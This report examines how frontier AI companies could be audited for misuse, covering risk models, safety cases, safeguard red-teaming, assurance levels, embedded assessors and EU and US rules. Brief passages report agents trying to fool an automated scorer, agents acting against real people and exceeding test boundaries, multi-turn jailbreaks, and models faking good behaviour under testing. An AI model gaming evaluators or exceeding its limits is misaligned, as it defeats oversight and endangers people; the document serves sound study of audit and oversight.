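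When the model attracts more attempts, most of the added harm comes from the larger number of people trying, including those the safeguards block. When outside defences improve, there is less crime than before the model existed, although the model still makes things slightly worse than they would be without it. Someone who stole the model's parameters could remove the safeguards entirely for themselves and anyone they shared the parameters with.

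The model's training does affect some of these numbers. A model that reliably refuses harmful requests lowers $s$, and an alignment audit might cover that. But auditors can't learn how many people will try, or how well hospitals back up their records, by examining a model's goals.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to make such estimates for real crimes in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models of different cyberattacks, each combining the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the damage a successful attack does. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk. No single factor explained most of the increase, so a test that measured only the chance of success would have missed a good part of it.

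The estimates are very uncertain. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of the attacks, and they disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the probabilities. For the other attacks, the researchers used language models in place of experts. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. If each of four factors could be three times too high or too low, their product could be wrong by a factor of 81.

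For similar reasons, GovAI researchers commenting on the U.S. AI Safety Institute's first draft advised against deciding whether to release a model by comparing a risk estimate with a fixed limit. They preferred limits based on what a model can do, together with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The calculation is still useful to an auditor, who can check each term in it.

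### The contents of a misuse audit

The Institute's guidelines describe much of what an auditor could ask for. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how an imaginary developer could combine the evidence into one argument. Together, the two documents cover most of what a misuse audit would need, though neither is an audit procedure.

Auditors would have to know whom the company is worried about. The Institute asks developers to write threat profiles before they train a model. A profile identifies who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, which of those tasks the model could help with, and what harm would follow. Auditors can compare the profiles with real crimes and ask specialists what is missing. For example, a company that has considered only lone amateurs may never have tested how much its model would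 help an experienced gang.

The next step is to find out what the model can do when it isn't refusing. The Institute wants evaluators to get the model's best performance by changing the prompts, adding software or training it further, because a determined attacker might do the same. Auditors would check how hard the company tried to get that performance, and whether the test questions had appeared in the training data, as OpenAI suspected after Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench.

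A model's high score doesn't establish how much a person gains from using it. Auditors need uplift studies to measure that. The computer-based and laboratory studies in biology had very different results, so auditors would have to check that a study's tasks, participants and model match the claims the company bases on it.

Tests of the safeguards come next, and Clymer and colleagues measure them in hours. Suppose a novice with an unrestricted model could reach a 1% chance of success after 100 hours of work. If getting past the safeguards takes another 60 hours, he reaches 1% only after 160 hours, and many people will have given up by then. In their model, the yearly risk is

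$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt,$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts, $D$ the damage from a success, $p(t)$ the chance of success after $t$ hours, and $f(t)$ describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The risk that a product adds is $R$ with the product and its safeguards, minus $R$ without the product.

The developer estimates the extra hours by paying a red team to get answers to a set of harmful requests and recording how long it takes. The result means little if the testers are worse at this than the attackers they represent. The Institute therefore recommends testers with relevant expertise, independence from the developer and no conflicting incentives. They should also know at least as much about the safeguards as an attacker would.

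Account bans need a separate test. If the company kept banning its testers, they would spend less time looking for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues propose letting testers continue, telling them each time they would have lost an account, and adding the time it takes to get a new one, which a second team would measure. For a product already in use, auditors could also sample past alarms and check how quickly anyone responded. This could reveal failures like OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face break-in.

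None of these safeguards stops someone who has stolen the weights, so auditors would check who can copy the weights, whether one employee could do it alone, and what happened when the company hired people to try to break in. The Institute goes further, saying that if a model is safe only as long as its weights stay secret, a company should not develop it until it has adequately controlled the risk of theft.

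The last part of the audit is the decision record, which shows what the company did with the evidence. The imaginary developer in the safety case releases a product only if the estimated risk is below a limit, keeps testing the safeguards after release, and corrects any problem within a month. Auditors of a real company would want to see who approved the release, what they knew at the time, and whether anyone objected. The Institute also suggests comparing past predictions about similar models with what happened, which would show whether the company's judgement deserves much trust.

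It is unclear whether a month is fast enough. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards, and in their example the risk took three months to cross the limit. They used illustrative figures and assumed a kind of harm that takes a novice at least two weeks of work. A criminal who needs only a few answers could finish long before the company responds. The researchers say they have no solution for such cases, and they call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

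### The company as well as the model

Auditors could do everything on this list well for only one of a company's models and still be wrong about the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this mistake, judging the whole from a part, an abstraction error. Brundage was also first author of the 2018 report on malicious use, and *Frontier AI Auditing* turns several of that report's concerns into proposals for what outsiders should check.

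They want audits to cover four categories of risk:

- intentional misuse
- unintended behaviour, which includes both misalignment and ordinary errors
- information security, such as the theft of a model or of users' data
- harms that emerge from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot

An alignment audit covers part of the second category. Even the full list leaves out some harms, such as economic upheaval, because auditors can't easily trace them to one company's decisions.

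Auditors can make an abstraction error in four ways, even when they are right about what they tested. Suppose they test a company's public chatbot and find that it refuses harmful requests. The company's engineers may be using a more capable version with fewer restrictions, which the auditors never saw. The company may relax a filter the week after the audit. A customer may build the chatbot into an agent that splits a harmful job into steps that each look innocent. Or a poorly guarded server may hold a copy of the weights, even though the public service is well protected.

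Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to look at the company's models, software, computing hardware and decision-making. Hardware matters because a large training run uses a lot of it. If the company can't account for its computing power, it may have built something it hasn't told the auditors about.

That much access takes time and money, so the authors propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

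| Level | What the auditors do | What they could still miss | When it might be feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Spend a few weeks or months on one system, largely trusting what the company tells them | Differences between the company's documents and its practice | Already feasible |
| 2, moderate | Spend months on several systems, interview staff and repeat some of the company's tests | Problems in areas they didn't sample, or a sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
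| 3, high | Monitor the company for years, with access to everything | Extremely sophisticated deception | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Check continuously, with inspections at short notice and tests of the hardware itself | Completely new ways of cheating | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the two highest levels assumed that significant investment would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues described the third level as at least very difficult at the time of writing, and the fourth as infeasible. They recommended the first level for every frontier developer and the second as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. Their cost estimates, which they called very uncertain, were $300,000 to $600,000 for the first level, $1 million or more for the second, and several million dollars a year for the third and fourth.

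The levels help prevent a common mistake, which is misjudging how strong an audit's conclusion is. "We found no evidence that this model can carry out a novel cyberattack" is a fairly weak statement after three weeks of testing, and a much stronger one from auditors who have had full access for two years. A reader who sees only the conclusion can't tell which kind of audit produced it.

The proposal is meant for companies that keep their weights private, and only some of it applies to open-weight models. It is based largely on experience in finance, aviation and other industries, so it is not yet clear whether auditors at a higher level would find more problems in an AI company. Several of its authors also work for organisations that assess AI systems and might get more work if companies adopted it. They do acknowledge how auditing can fail, citing Enron's auditors, who depended heavily on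 large clients for their income.

### Is alignment the deeper problem?

Some people will object that auditors have limited time and should spend it on alignment. A misaligned system could cause harm that no human wanted, and if it became powerful enough, the harm could be far worse than anything a criminal would attempt. It could also behave well during tests, which would make every other test unreliable.

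A misuse audit needs evidence about alignment. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues includes the claim that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. If that claim is false, the red team may have spent weeks measuring refusals that disappear after release. In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues defended the claim partly by arguing that language models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That argument is less reassuring after the Hugging Face break-in, in which agents tried to learn how to fool an automated scorer.

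Better evidence about alignment can't replace the rest of the misuse audit. Auditors could know for certain that a model has no hidden goals and still not know whether its filters work or whether a thief could copy it. Some of the work, such as testing a model's hacking ability and checking the security of its weights, serves both alignment and misuse audits.

People who think an AI takeover is by far the greatest danger could reasonably give alignment the larger share of the budget. They would need another argument to give misuse nothing, especially since people already misuse AI and researchers still debate the possibility of a takeover.

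### Would auditors spread dangerous knowledge?

A misuse audit could itself help someone cause harm. Auditors need models that don't refuse harmful requests, and they may see unpatched software flaws or detailed biological results. Giving more people access to these models and findings, and storing them on more computers, makes leaks and theft more likely.

Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to limit this. Auditors can work at the company's premises or on monitored computers, and only part of the team needs to see the most sensitive material. The public can read a shortened report, while the company's board and sometimes a regulator get the full one. Financial auditors and lawyers working on mergers already use similar arrangements. Some newer techniques would let auditors test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but researchers have so far tried them only on small systems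 that aren't in commercial use.

Auditors can replace some of the dangerous tasks with harmless ones, and much of a misuse audit doesn't involve dangerous knowledge. An auditor doesn't need to know biology to check whether anyone responded to an alarm or whether a manager overruled the safety team.

Testing still carries some danger. The evaluation in which the AI Security Institute's agents acted against real people is a good reason to limit the riskiest tests to a few well-protected teams, particularly in biology, where a software update can't fix a weakness. Other auditors can check these teams' methods without seeing all their findings.

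### Does a wider scope make an audit shallower?

An auditor who has to cover biology, hacking, security and company politics may do all of them badly. Some of these subjects have few experts, and the Institute notes that information about the most serious threats may be closely guarded. Auditors with a long list of topics are also more likely to treat each one as a formality.

The standards are unsettled too. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports a notable lack of stable scientific consensus about managing the risks of frontier AI, and new practices that often don't fit established risk management. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own rule on when to release a model, but judging whether the rule was good enough is much harder.

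Brundage and colleagues answer that no single audit has to cover everything, as long as a company's audits together do. A lead auditor can bring in specialists. This would work best if each specialist published a separate conclusion and the lead auditor listed what nobody had examined. A single overall grade would be a mistake, because a company with excellent alignment research but badly protected weights might get a respectable average, which would hide its most important problem.

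The objection is stronger when money is short. With $500,000, a company could probably pay for a careful audit of one or two subjects or a hurried audit of six. The careful audit is usually better, as long as the company doesn't advertise it as a safety audit of the whole business.

### Don't developers know their systems best?

Developers do have important advantages over outsiders. The U.S. AI Safety Institute says that a model's initial developers have the most insight into its design and basic capabilities. Developers can also run far more tests than an outsider with a few weeks of access, and they see how people use the product.

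Developers may not want to know everything their models can do. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that a developer's incentives depend on the kind of misuse. If its testers find that a model gives out dangerous information, the developer can train the model to stop and avoid bad publicity. But suppose the testers build the best hacking system they can around the model, and it works using only requests that honest security staff also make. The developer can't prevent this misuse without making the model useless to security staff. It would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing something people could use for attacks, so it would be better off not finding out. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want third parties to lead this kind of testing.

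Companies sometimes test for dangerous capabilities despite the incentive not to look, as OpenAI's published tests of Astra and its Critical rating show. But OpenAI can restrict who uses Astra's hacking abilities, which makes discovering them less awkward than Narayanan and Kapoor assumed in 2024. A company that couldn't afford to restrict its main product would have more reason not to look.

Brundage and colleagues cite safety issues that outside testers at the British and American government institutes found before models were released, and that the developers then addressed. Those testers still needed the developers' help to access the models. An auditor can also use the developer's knowledge, by interviewing its engineers and repeating a sample of their tests, while reaching its own conclusion.

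Outsiders can have conflicts of interest too. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that until recently, much of the evidence on biological risks from language models came from groups that depended on a few effective altruism funders. An auditor paid mainly by the companies it examines has the opposite problem, because it could lose its next contract if its report is harsh. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose these relationships and to wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited. For the two highest levels of audit, they want someone other than the company to pay.

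## Who checks for misuse today, and what do the rules require?

Developers do most of the checking for misuse. Government institutes and a few private evaluators also test dangerous capabilities and safeguards, usually with the developer's cooperation. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some outsiders work inside their companies, but most of that work concerns how the models behave rather than what a malicious customer could do with them. European rules cover several kinds of misuse, while the main American state laws rely heavily on companies to write and follow their own safety policies.

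### Developers' own teams

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety policies for their most advanced models, and four more joined later. Twelve had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All the policies in METR's first comparison, in 2024, already addressed misuse by setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

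The companies also run many of the tests. At OpenAI, a model has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that an internal advisory group may review these decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes similar work at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, much of which stays in-house.

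In-house teams have the best access, but their methods can all miss the same problem. Kumari reports that Anthropic published a paper on November 13 criticising tests that send a model one prompt and count how often it refuses. A model may refuse a harmful request at first, then help after the user gradually changes the context over twenty messages. An auditor who only confirmed that a company had run its usual tests would also miss this failure.

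### Government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has the clearest public role in testing for misuse. It lists misuse among its priorities, particularly AI help with chemical and biological weapons and with cyberattacks. It publishes many of its results, including those from tests on simulated company networks. Its American counterpart is the federal testing centre CAISI, now called CAISSI. Both have tested Anthropic's classifiers.

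OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with the two institutes as voluntary. Voluntary agreements let government experts see models early, without waiting for a law, but a company could stop cooperating after an embarrassing result.

### Private evaluators

Private evaluators tend to specialise. SecureBio works on biology and Irregular on cybersecurity, while METR, Apollo Research and Transluce mostly study how models behave. They depend on developers for access to anything that isn't public. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited model access, information and time, which can make their work less rigorous. For example, an evaluator who only has the public version of a model may measure its refusals instead of its abilities.

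Evaluators can also lack control over what they publish. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the model's unedited reasoning and a "railfree" version, much more than customers get. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication.

More access also brings risks, especially in cybersecurity tests with lowered safeguards. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which models went beyond a test's intended boundaries. OpenAI blamed a combination of the test settings, the controls and the models' growing abilities.

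### OpenAI's four agreements

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations whose staff would work as embedded assessors.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records |
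| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later the systems that monitor models | Sets its own priorities for the first assessment, within one training run and the access OpenAI agrees to |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers and will publish some findings |

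None of the four has the job of finding out how much a model would help a criminal. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the subjects as alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The initial assessments concern models "during training and internal use", according to a fuller passage from the same announcement quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They therefore don't cover a fraudster with a ChatGPT account, although the word "safeguards" might suggest that they address misuse.

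Apollo, for example, will assess four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that demanding tests don't elicit such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. All four could be true of a model that willingly writes malicious software for a paying customer.

### Why alignment came first

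The year's incidents with AI agents explain much of this emphasis. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links the agreements to the Hugging Face break-in and the disclosures that followed, including the hacking of an Australian government website. California sued OpenAI the same week, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The summer's events give companies an obvious reason to ask outsiders whether their models will stay within their instructions.

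There is also a practical argument for using embedded assessors this way. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which GovAI published in September, points out that outsiders have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, although the risks also depend on how developers use and govern them internally. GovAI recommends starting with at least three subjects: how a company monitors its own agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. Anyone with a customer account can test whether OpenAI's public product refuses to write an exploit, but an assessor needs internal access to study how an unreleased model behaves inside the company.

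That argument holds for only some parts of a misuse audit. An auditor can't use a customer account to find out whether staff respond to alarms about dangerous accounts, how carefully they vet applicants for trusted access, or who can copy the model's weights. Embedded assessors would be well placed to check all three. GovAI's second subject, agents' permissions, might lead them to some of the same computer systems, but they would be checking what an agent could do there, rather than what a thief or a careless employee could do.

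GovAI also wants assessments to be continuous, with detailed reports at least every quarter. OpenAI's pilots with Transluce and Apollo last six weeks and four months, although the company plans further work. Transluce expects to return in early 2027 for a more complete assessment, but it and OpenAI haven't settled the details.

### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic began earlier and gave one evaluator more freedom. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six people got company computers, office space and access to internal systems broadly similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. The six can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without the company's approval,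 subject to limited redactions.

Anthropic gives evaluators three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes the other two. Evaluators at the middle level get more information than those at the lowest and can publish without approval. Those at the lowest level, including SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results.

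So SecureBio, the only biology specialist on Anthropic's list, has the weakest right to publish. Some restriction is reasonable in biology, but a company could remove dangerous details without having the power to veto the conclusion. If SecureBio found that a filter didn't work, the public might learn of it only if Anthropic agreed.

METR's remit at Anthropic is broad enough to include misuse, but its first report under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

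That assessment also gave Anthropic more room to redact than the October announcement suggested. UA.News reports that Anthropic can request redactions only in narrow categories such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of a model's architecture. For the November report, according to METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but they have to rely on METR's account of what was in them.

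### Misuse in OpenAI's wider plans

OpenAI hasn't left misuse out of its plans for outside assessment. In September it published four areas that it wants assessors to cover, which Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists:

- the company's safety cases for training, internal use and release
- its most important safeguards
- capabilities in chemistry, biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement
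- serious incidents of misalignment

The second area includes direct tests for misuse. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that assessors would examine whether safeguards survive attempts to get around them and prevent uplift in cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI wants assessors to have "grey box" access, which usually means knowing only partly how the safeguards work. Developers would have time to fix problems before the assessors published, and could request redactions.

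OpenAI has used outside testers before. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party tests of both capabilities and safeguards, and *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives advice on designing them. Outside testers have therefore examined misuse through separate evaluations, while OpenAI's first embedded assessors concentrate on alignment. The company's own conduct after release, such as its response to alarms, is covered least because checking it requires both inside access and a focus on misuse.

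### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms they could cause. A developer can show that it complies by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Developers that don't sign the code must still meet the Act's requirements.

The code names four systemic risks that every signatory must consider. Three are largely about misuse: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. The fourth is loss of control over a model. The list is wider than the one in California's law, and including manipulation matters because AI systems can be so persuasive.

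Signatories have to test their models for these risks and report to the EU's AI Office. They must also normally bring in independent outside evaluators. Exceptions apply, for example, when a model is similar to one that a developer has already shown to be safe, or when the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

This is a substantive check because the evaluators test the model itself instead of only reading the company's policy. But the developer still decides how much risk is acceptable, within limits that the AI Office can question. The code also calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice, as Charnock and colleagues point out. One company could give evaluators a version without safeguards for two months, another could give them the public version for a week, and both could claim to have complied.

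### California

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is the most influential American approach. It applies to developers of models trained with very large computing power, but its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, report serious incidents to the state and publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

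*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment led by Scott Singer, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. The law therefore relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies powers to verify the companies' claims. The report calls the law a critical first step and recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluation. One contributor has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third works at Transluce.

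The law covers some kinds of misuse but not others. It concerns catastrophic risks, which it defines as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon counts, but a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal directed a model through an attack on a group of hospitals and approved each important step, the attack could cause more than $1 billion in damage and still fall outside that part of the definition.

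SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit. A company has to describe how it uses outside evaluators, but it can choose how much to use them. A compliance check would mostly test whether the company followed its own framework, so a company that set a weak threshold for cyber misuse could still pass.

Two other Californian measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the oversight of people who audit AI systems. This could help, since a company's claim that it passed an audit is worth little if anyone can call themselves an auditor. But neither measure makes audits compulsory, so they don't address developers that never hire an auditor.

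### Illinois, New York and Washington

California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to the Carnegie report. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like SB 53, it focuses on catastrophic harm and relies on companies to publish their safety practices and report incidents.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028. This addresses the most obvious weakness of the Californian law, but its effect will depend on what the auditors have to judge. If a company's framework promises to test each new model's ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, an auditor who checks only compliance will confirm that the test took place, while one who checks substance will also ask whether the novices had enough time and whether the result supports the company's conclusion. Checking substance requires biologists. Annual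 audits are also slow when a company can release several models in a year.

In September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent assessment. It leaves them a lot of room to choose what gets assessed. OpenAI says that its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the assessments meet those commitments. If so, a company can fulfil its commitment to independent assessment with assessors who look only at alignment and monitoring. The FRONTIER Act is still a proposal, so it doesn't require any checks.

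| Rule | Misuse in scope | Who checks, and against what |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Weapons, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation | The developer tests its own model, normally with outside evaluators as well |
| California SB 53 | Weapons, and cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight | The state can check whether a company follows its own framework, with no compulsory audit |
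| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic harm, on similar lines to California | Companies publish their practices and report incidents |
| Illinois SB 315 | A framework similar to California's | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 |
| White House accord | Depends on what a company and its assessors agree | Outside assessors, on terms the company accepts |

### Are the assessors independent?

OpenAI's agreements drew criticism within days. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can approve assessors' staff in many cases and can choose which OpenAI employees the assessors speak to. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral critic, but the assessors' own announcements support much of its factual case. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, for example, states that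 Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what an assessor has overlooked. If someone who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who wanted to report that a manager had ignored an alarm might therefore reasonably keep quiet.

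Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information from these conversations, however useful, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and explain how that limits its conclusions.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. The agreements also contain some real protections. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, controls its own report and will document any access that OpenAI refuses. It can take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the unredacted report, but the public version can't include results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

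An assessor that refuses payment can still have reasons to please the company. Transluce, for example, hopes OpenAI will grant it broader access in 2027. Goodfire's position is more awkward because, according to a report Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. He also thinks Goodfire's assessment resembles contract work. The assessment may be very useful to OpenAI's engineers, but it is weaker evidence for anyone else.

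The critics are right that this isn't the access Altman promised, but the findings won't necessarily be worthless or flattering. Wijk and colleagues' investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was also short and subject to redactions, yet its findings were unflattering to OpenAI.

### Can a few people keep up?

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. Banks get teams of examiners with decades of established practice, whereas METR has six people who must read the company's internal records and design their own tests. John Strand, who owns another security firm, welcomed the arrangement as the kind of oversight people had been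 asking for.

Reading transcripts at random is a decent way to find common faults but a poor way to find serious misuse, which is rare. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose six people each read 50 randomly chosen transcripts a day for 80 working days, or 24,000 in total. If the company has 10 million transcripts, the team will see 0.24% of them. If 1,000 of the 10 million contain a serious problem, the team has about a 91% chance of finding at least one. If only 100 do, the chance falls to about 21%.

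Assessors can do better by searching for suspicious material, and they increasingly use AI for this. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had so much to read that they delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, though they acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. According to Mother Jones, one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' results often lacked key details or were wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. AI may eventually make audits much faster, but for now people still have to check its work.

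More staff wouldn't solve every problem, because the tests themselves are unreliable. Even with a complete record of a company's tests, an auditor would still have to decide whether the results meant anything. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology accepts that outside assessment can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise. But it cautions that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend, and that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system in different settings.

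### Harms that the rules leave out

The Center also notes that people disagree about which risks matter most. The American state laws largely settle this by focusing on catastrophes, which leaves out many civil rights violations. If a landlord uses a model to find excuses for rejecting tenants of one ethnic group, that is misuse, and it may do lasting damage to hundreds of families. But an audit designed around SB 53 would not need to check for it, because the harm is far less than 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in lost property.

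Housing discrimination is already illegal, so the tenants have a remedy that doesn't depend on an AI audit, but they would have to discover the discrimination first. The landlord's requests are in the AI company's records, which neither the tenants nor the housing authorities can normally see. An auditor concerned about privacy might not want to search those records for individual landlords, but could check whether the company looks for this kind of misuse and what it does when it finds some.
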